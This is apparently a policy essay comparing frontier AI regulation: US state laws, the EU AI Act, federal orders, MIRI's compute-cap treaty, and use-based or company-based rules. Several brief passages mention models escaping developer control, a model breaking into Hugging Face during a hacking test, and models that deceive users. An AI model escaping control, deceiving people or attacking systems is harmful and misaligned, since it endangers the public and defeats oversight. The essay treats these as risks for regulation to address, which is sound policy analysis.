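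Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It follows the same model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) but is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act requires disclosure statements from January 2027, and frameworks and audits from January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

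An audit of this kind can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough or whether a model is safe. An earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois bill set the same maximum penalties as New York and made failure to arrange an audit a violation.

| Instrument | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
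| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No revenue test | Report training plans, security and test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose model; developer can contest the presumption | Notify, test, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
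| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 | Computing cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training; no unreasonably risky release; yearly audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | General-purpose model; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
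| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus disclosure statement; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to New York, plus yearly independent audit | Signed July 2026; duties begin in 2027 and 2028 |

### One run under four laws

Suppose a California company earned $2 billion in 2026 and sells AI models in Europe, New York and Illinois. It has never trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. On 4 January 2027, its board approves a general-purpose model with 375 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 6 × 375 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^25. The company sets aside another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

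Training starts on 1 February on 50,000 H100 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, as Meta's did, the cluster performs 2 × 10^19. The run passes 10^25 operations on the sixth day. Pre-training ends on the 53rd day, and the run passes 10^26 on about the 58th, during reinforcement learning, if the chips keep up the same speed.

The company cannot wait for either of those days, because it knows the model will pass 10^25 once the board has approved the plan. It must notify the AI Office by 18 January, two weeks before training begins. The notice can include evidence that the model will not pose systemic risk, although the company has no finished model to test.

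California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started a training run and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. The company therefore meets the definition on 1 February, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It must have a published safety framework from then on, but it does not have to tell California that this run has started. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements before the company does any of the development there. If it trains the model entirely elsewhere, the statements are due before it offers the model in those states.

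If the company releases the model on 1 June, it must publish its transparency report and risk summaries by that day. The EU also requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, and expects the work on systemic risk to continue while the model is on the market. If the company discovers a critical safety incident at noon on 10 June, it has until noon on 13 June to report it to New York and Illinois, and until 25 June to report it to California. In 2028 it must hire its first auditor under the Illinois rules.

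If the company had left out reinforcement learning, the model would have stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, and only the European duties would have applied. If it decided in April to add that training after all, using another 2 × 10^25 operations, the state laws would apply from then, because later training by the same developer counts toward their thresholds. An outside firm that fine-tuned the finished model with little computing would probably not become a frontier developer in California or New York, since that status depends on how much computing the firm itself used or intends to use.

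### No federal statute

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a voluntary system for "covered frontier models", described in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers from the American firm Cravath. Government agencies use a classified benchmark to choose which models are covered, and developers can give the government access 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, but the administration shortened it after industry complained.

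A developer cannot calculate its benchmark result before training, and because the threshold is secret, it may not know even afterwards which side of the threshold the result falls on. The lawyers interviewed raise the problem of secrecy themselves.

The federal government has power to act even without a statute. In June 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic said it could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users on 12 June. The government lifted the order at the end of the month, though Mythos 5 remained restricted for organisations outside the United States. No compute threshold appears in this account of the episode.

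In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as one of the administration's industry-led safeguards and contrasts it with several bipartisan bills in Congress. Between them, the bills would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before release, and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law when he wrote in November.

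Anthropic published a policy framework for a federal law in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its AI research spending exceeded $1 billion a year. The spending condition would cover well-funded laboratories with few sales, which the state laws mostly do not.

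The draft bill would require these developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review each company regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

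The bill would let only one federal department suspend a model, a power that California, New York and Illinois do not give their regulators. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic would be among the companies regulated, and would gain a single national set of rules in place of several state ones.

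## The case for an upper limit on training runs

Current laws allow a developer to train a model of any size, provided that it reports the model and manages the risks. Supporters of a training cap, a compute threshold above which training is illegal, think these laws would not protect against their greatest worry, a model so dangerous that nobody could reliably contain it once it existed. They argue that governments would have to stop the training run.

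In an early proposal, Aguirre (2023) called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, published a much more detailed plan in November 2025. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

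### Why a test may come too late

Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher who also co-wrote the draft treaty, bases the argument in *The Closing Window* on the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. He says that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. A government that wants to prevent training therefore has to watch large data centres, while one that wants to stop people running a finished model would have to watch every small cluster with enough memory to hold it.

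Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a developer that erased every copy could not prove it to a rival state. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a disaster directly, substantially help someone develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automated AI research would qualify even if it could do no other harm. It might discover ways to train its successors with less compute, and it would need only inference compute to do so. A cap that prevented such models would have to stop development well before anyone could build a model capable of causing a catastrophe by itself.

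If regulators waited for capability tests, they would act after training, when containment might already be impossible. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, an ideal rule would limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought of. It still proposes using broad tests to revise a compute threshold. Regulators would lower the threshold if a new model matched an older one's scores with less training compute.

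Aguirre gives a commercial reason for a limit in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Once a company has built a system at great cost, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it.

The Hugging Face break-in gives the argument some support, because the harm happened during a capability test of a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But the damage was limited, and the incident does not show that a model could be impossible to contain. Barnett's point about deletion is stronger between rival states than within one country. A national regulator could put inspectors in a developer's data centre from the first day of training, but neither China nor the United States could easily confirm that a company in the other country had destroyed a model.

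### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It argues that developers are not on track to make such a system pursue human interests, and that one with other goals could plausibly drive humanity to extinction. The treaty would hold back general-purpose AI until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

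Under the treaty, anyone could carry out a new training run of up to 10^22 operations without permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and supervision. Larger runs would be illegal, although an international technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 operations, would fall in the supervised range, while Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10^24, would be illegal to train. Before training a model in the supervised range, a developer would have to give the technical body its code, supervised access to all its data, and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained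 model and pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

The count differs slightly from the European one. It uses the total number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. A 32-bit operation would count as two, so a developer could not stay under the cap by doing fewer operations at higher precision.

People could keep using models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could realistically stop people running them. The treaty would instead limit further training of these older models to 10^23 operations. This limit would rule out some smaller updates as well as major upgrades. Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 used about 1% as much compute as its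 pre-training, or roughly 3.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly four times the limit.

To enforce these rules, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a monitored facility. Private companies could still own the chips and use them to run permitted models. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was using the chips for illegal training. They could also require slow network cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. Chips that inspectors could not verify would have to be switched off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory.

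If a country or group broke the rules described in MIRI's *Summary*, other countries could respond with sanctions, asset restrictions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards.

### Why MIRI sets the cap below today's models

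MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI system that could do AI research without people. Scaling laws do not provide the answer, because methods and data keep improving and a lower prediction error does not correspond directly to a particular dangerous ability.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the driver should brake. It also notes that, by late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological or chemical weapons. It therefore put the cap far below the compute of frontier models, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. A run of 10^24 operations would cost only about a million dollars.

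The low cap also accounts for progress before the treaty starts. MIRI imagined a delay of one or two years, during which better methods and data would make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the fall appears much faster in more recent data. Llama 3 used 38 times as much compute as the cap would allow, so even at the threefold rate, a developer could match it within the cap about three years after its 2024 release.

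After the treaty took effect, MIRI would be relying on two assumptions that it calls gambles. The first is that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 operations and the methods known when the treaty began. The second is that secret research would not lower the requirement to 10^22 operations, the size below which training runs would not be inspected.

The comparison with fog is a good argument for caution, but it supports a cap of 10^23 just as much as one of 10^25. A driver also loses very little by braking, whereas Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice beneficial AI capabilities. The choice of 10^24 rests mainly on experience with existing models, which MIRI considered safe at that size and at much larger sizes.

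MIRI chose the 16-chip limit to fit the training cap. It says that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, so that anyone training on an unmonitored cluster would find it impractical to break the cap. The arithmetic is correct if each chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 trillion) = 63 million seconds, or 731 days

This is the chip's 16-bit peak, which no real training run sustains. Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved with 16-bit numbers, the run would take almost five years. MIRI's figure is therefore close to the shortest time a violator would need with current methods, which is the right figure for a safety limit. The same cluster could reach 10^22 operations, where supervision begins,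 in 7.3 days.

### Caps a thousand times higher

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the numerical thresholds in four proposals, including the MIRI treaty, Aguirre's plan, and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025). In the table, "regulated" means that a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Speed prohibited above | Speed regulated above |
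| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than the others. Their own paper gives 10^25 operations as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like the EU's rule than a ban. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the stricter label may reflect what the team intended.

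MIRI would ban every run that Miotti and Aguirre would regulate. The highest caps are a thousand times MIRI's, mostly because the caps have different purposes. Aguirre's is meant to prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence. He says that a cap would have to be quite low to stop less extreme systems that could still severely disrupt society, and he would control those by other means. Companies would be strictly liable for any highly capable, general and autonomous system, meaning that they would pay for harm it caused even if they had not been careless. They would also need licences, and would have to show that the most capable systems were safe before developing them. Because these rules would apply below the cap, Aguirre could set it higher than the compute used for any model that existed in 2025.

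Scher and colleagues do not trust a licensing authority to approve very advanced AI systems because, they argue, nobody yet knows how to make one safe, "including regulators or an international standards body". Their cap therefore has to prevent the danger almost on its own, and so needs a large safety margin.

*A Narrow Path* combines a high cap with strong central control. Aguirre describes it as a plan to put all frontier development under a single international body. He would support it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

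The proposals also differ on speed limits. Aguirre would restrict how fast a finished model can run, because more inference compute can make a model more capable. MIRI's treaty puts no such limit on older models. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second is about the top 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100 chips, and Miotti's limit of 10^19 is about that of 10,000.

### Hidden chips

A high cap is much easier to enforce. At Meta's speed, a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in 29 days but would take 79 years to reach a cap of 10^27 operations. A violator would need about 80,000 chips to break the higher cap within a year.

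Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a secret data centre must be before other countries are likely to find it. At around 10,000 H100s, it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually spot it. At 1,000 chips, it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and looks ordinary from outside. If the owner is actively hiding it, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

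The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They could also use sales records to look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest with further work, but that around a million would probably remain unaccounted for.

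MIRI concedes that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, but argues that such a cluster would be too slow to matter and that someone might notice a training run lasting two years. This argument works for one small cluster but not for many working together. Ten of them could reach the cap in 73 days if they trained a single model without losing efficiency. The treaty would treat them as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that they were connected. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which training worked about as well with a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. MIRI would therefore restrict research on distributed training, which spreads a run over separate sites.

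Scher and colleagues also rely on rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with data-centre engineers, and short-notice inspections to find clusters too small for satellites to detect. They acknowledge that locating fewer than 100 chips may still be quite difficult. Their plan is therefore stronger against large commercial developers, which cannot hide, than against a government willing to cheat.

### Limits on research

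A cap on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a training run that now takes 16 H100s would take only one after about two and a half years. To enforce the cap, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

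They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips and make the cap useless.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that significantly improves general-purpose models or greatly reduces the compute needed to train them. The restrictions would also cover distributed training and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide whether a topic was banned or could continue under monitoring. If a topic was banned, governments would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, publishing or teaching the research. Research on particular applications could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

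Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say these are justified only because they are necessary. They point to American nuclear law, which treats some information as secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. That precedent is legally uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech.

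Enforcement would depend on knowing who does the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Barnett adds that a country might refuse to let inspectors into its classified programmes even if it was doing no forbidden work there.

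*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats three factors as important to verification. There are few experts, they need compute to test their ideas, and AI research is likely to be automated. The paper leaves open which research a treaty should forbid, but that question is hard to postpone. A vague ban could deter harmless work, and a narrow one could miss a breakthrough as important as the transformer. If AI systems learned to do the research, tracking human experts would achieve little. Barnett accepts this and concludes that governments should act before such systems exist.

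A commenter on MIRI's post thought that superintelligence might need only 10^20 operations, about as many as one H100 can perform in a day. No government could enforce a cap that low, so the commenter argued that a plan should not depend on a cap. In that case, the limits on research would be the only protection in MIRI's treaty. The treaty's supporters have to assume that superintelligence needs far more compute than a home computer can supply, and that restrictions on research can keep the requirement that high.

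### A disputed danger and missing political will

Many people accept that AI is risky but not that the risk justifies a ban. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That is a large minority, but they were assessing a future technology, not models trained with 10^24 operations.

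Scher and colleagues reply that society would not accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology, so a ban would be justified even if they had overestimated the danger. Their argument depends less on the exact probability than on whether a milder policy could reduce the risk as much. They consider two alternatives. The first is to build defences against AI attacks, but they expect at least one new weapon to be cheap to use and too hard to stop. The second is for companies to use AI to solve the safety problem, but Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both trustworthy and capable enough.

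Others fear that a treaty with the power to track chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers and suggest narrow legal authority and public reporting as safeguards. They think the greater danger is that one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only those who expect that, without a treaty, someone will build a superintelligence and keep control of it.

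Barnett argues more modestly that governments unconvinced of the danger should still preserve their ability to impose a cap later, because some changes would be almost impossible to reverse. Researchers cannot unlearn a more efficient training method, and a company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Tracking chips now would cost relatively little and would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety methods. The treaty's other powers, such as foreign approval of training runs, would be much harder to justify as a precaution.

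Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they do not think one country could achieve much alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss, and that governments would then need a plan ready. It suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each country begins to track its own chips. The two countries would next notify each other of major training runs, then negotiate limits on training and jointly test inspection methods.

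Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States move first. The administration would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. American officials would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that the pause might end if they refused.

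## The case for regulating applications or companies instead

Training caps and the milder compute thresholds both select models by the size of the training run. Many critics agree that AI needs new rules but would not base them on training size. Some would regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, regardless of the model. Others would regulate the few companies that lead AI development and examine everything they do, including work that involves no new model.

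### Rules for uses

The same general-purpose model can draft a job advertisement, rank applicants, and help a hacker break into a network, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Harm also depends on circumstances the user controls, such as whether someone checks the output before acting on it. Supporters of use-based regulation therefore want legal duties to apply where the harm occurs. Much existing law works this way. Fraud and employment discrimination, for example, are illegal whether or not AI is involved. Rules on development, by contrast, add costs to research that may never harm anyone.

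These arguments had prominent supporters in 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed the bill and said that lawmakers should regulate applications, not the technology behind them. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model trained with 10^26 operations, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

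Anjney Midha, then a partner at Horowitz's firm, made a more technical objection in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with anjney midha*. He called it "completely flawed" to tie regulation to a fixed number of operations, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, and he predicted that the bill would soon burden start-ups. Cheaper computing would bring more developers over the threshold, but better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less compute and stay below it. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it had a financial interest in the outcome.

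Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He pointed instead to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days to address specific, known risks.

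Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as large ones. This concern does not particularly favour regulating uses, since a legislature that shared it might instead extend safety testing to small models, which would burden more developers than SB 1047 would have. His point about basic functions also overstated the bill's effect on users. The bill would have placed duties on developers of very large models and on the companies supplying their computing power, but not on a shop that used such a model to answer customers.

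Newsom was open to some regulation of development. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and clear penalties. He wanted these measures to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

### Hiring, hacking and harm during testing

The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold, but it also contains the best-known example of use-based regulation. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections. These categories apply regardless of the model's size. The Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, and design it so that people can supervise it. An organisation that uses the system will have to assign competent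 staff to supervise it.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool gives lower scores to people who have taken time off to raise children. A use-based law suits this case well because the employer can compare the scores of different groups and the vendor can change the tool. A compute threshold or a rule aimed at leading AI companies would miss a vendor with a small model. Even if the vendor had built the tool on a very large model, testing whether that model can help with biological weapons would not reveal the bias.

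It is difficult to decide which uses of AI should count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to jobs, banking, insurance, healthcare and other services. It covered small intermediate decisions as well as final ones. A small firm that advertised a job on social media could therefore have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An employer that used a chatbot to help write the job description could have needed one too.

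Ball and Ramakrishnan present both results as absurd, but the advertising example is less clear. The European list expressly includes systems that target job advertisements, and there is a reason to cover them, since people who never see an advertisement cannot apply. The chatbot example is easier to exclude because the AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision, provided they do not profile people.

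A use-based law can also cost more than its supporters expect, because far more organisations use AI than develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that HB 1709 would have made ordinary businesses answer technical questions that even AI researchers find hard. They argue that some businesses would have avoided AI and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers, even though new general-purpose technologies usually spread best through many local experiments. The argument is plausible, but they don't estimate the cost or how many firms the bill would have deterred.

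Enforcement is hard too. New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets employers judge for themselves whether their tools fall within its scope. An outsider who finds no published audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt, a problem researchers call "null compliance". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, cites the law as a warning about letting regulated organisations decide whether a rule covers them.

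Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a power company. This is already illegal almost everywhere, so a new rule against it would add little. Annex III would not help much either, because it covers AI that the power company uses as a safety component in running the grid, but not AI that someone else uses to attack the grid. A legislature could require online coding assistants to refuse requests for attacks, but the companies offering them may know little about what the underlying model can do. The criminal could also avoid these services by downloading a model.

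Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about models that deceive people. Training produces the tendency to deceive, and users can seldom detect it. They would be even less likely to detect it if the model were defrauding them. But rules for developers also have a gap. If a small model from an obscure company gave the criminal the same help, neither a compute threshold nor a rule for leading companies would have required anyone to test it. The police and the power company's defences would have to deal with the attack.

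Harm that occurs while a model is being tested is the hardest case for use-based regulation. The main model in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was not part of any product. A legislature could classify hacking tests as a high-risk use and require developers to contain them, but it would then in effect be regulating development.

Existing law may still provide a remedy after the harm. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, the suit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. If the state wins, the prospect of similar suits will give other developers a reason to contain their tests, without regulators having to set a compute threshold or list regulated uses. But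 a court can respond only after an attack, and California filed this suit four months after the attack in question.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security. In November, Newsom endorsed an expert panel's recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 two years earlier for ignoring how people used AI, but he was now proposing oversight of models that nobody outside the developer had used.

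### Rules for companies

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI policy analyst Dean Ball argued that the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order was really a way to choose companies. He wrote that the basic aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to tell the government about their plans, and he thought the threshold was adequate for that temporary purpose. Caputo (2025) likewise notes that regulators could find the large companies by tracking the resources pre-training needs, and so put the burden on those best able to bear it. If the law's real target is a group of companies, it could select them directly.

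Ball developed this idea with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, shortly before joining the White House science office. In their sample statute, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must involve training models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say a legislature could count spending on computing alone.

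Supporters of regulating companies argue that much of the danger comes from a company's activities as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes training much more efficient. It might fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. A rule that covered only the properties of models would not address any of these.

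Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that is very good at acting independently but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a second, much weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately might not reveal the danger they could pose together. Similarly, hundreds of small models working together might do things that none could do alone, even if each was trained with too little compute to cross a threshold.

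Ball and Ramakrishnan's main comparison is between banks and medicines. Once a medicine has left the factory, its manufacturer's later actions do not normally make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve the product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI services are more like banking, because the developer keeps changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. The comparison with banking is weaker for models whose weights the developer has published. Like the medicine, these models have left the company's control, so supervising the company no longer makes the copies safer.

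Company-based rules would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to new software. A law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in their systems, with additional reports before any decision likely to increase the danger substantially. Officials would still have to judge which capabilities and decisions were serious enough to report.

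### Whether a spending line would last

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Ball had earlier pointed out that a fixed compute threshold covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and that raising the threshold means missing smaller models that have caught up with the large ones of a year or two before.

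Complaints that compute thresholds burden smaller developers and that they miss frontier models both appeared within a week in late 2026. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers, since leading models used about 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Days later, a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quoted a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26. If that secondhand account is right, many of Anthropic's models fall below California's threshold, while a threshold of 10^25 would still cover smaller companies.

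A spending threshold would become outdated in the same ways, though perhaps more slowly. More companies will spend $1 billion a year on AI as the industry grows, and better algorithms will reduce the spending needed for a dangerous model. The threshold is also high compared with the cost of one run. At 2024 prices, $1 billion would have rented the chips for about seven runs of 10^26 operations, so a new company could train one such model, spend little on other research, and stay well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that spending will be the more stable measure, but they offer no data on how either measure has performed.

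A spending test covers well-funded laboratories that have no sales, which the revenue tests in American state laws miss. It applies to them in the year they plan to spend the money.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that thresholds based on a company's general size could cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI, and could miss leading AI developers that have few employees. A threshold based only on spending on general-purpose AI largely avoids this. For example, a bank that spent heavily on fraud detection would probably fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition. But someone would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments qualified as covered research, and those decisions could become as technical as counting the operations in a training run.

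A developer might also divide its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies split up this way as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They add that an attempt would be easy to notice because the United States has only five to ten frontier companies.

They have a weaker answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They argue that strict controls on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but accept that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their proposal would still help governments learn about a new danger from the companies likely to encounter it first.

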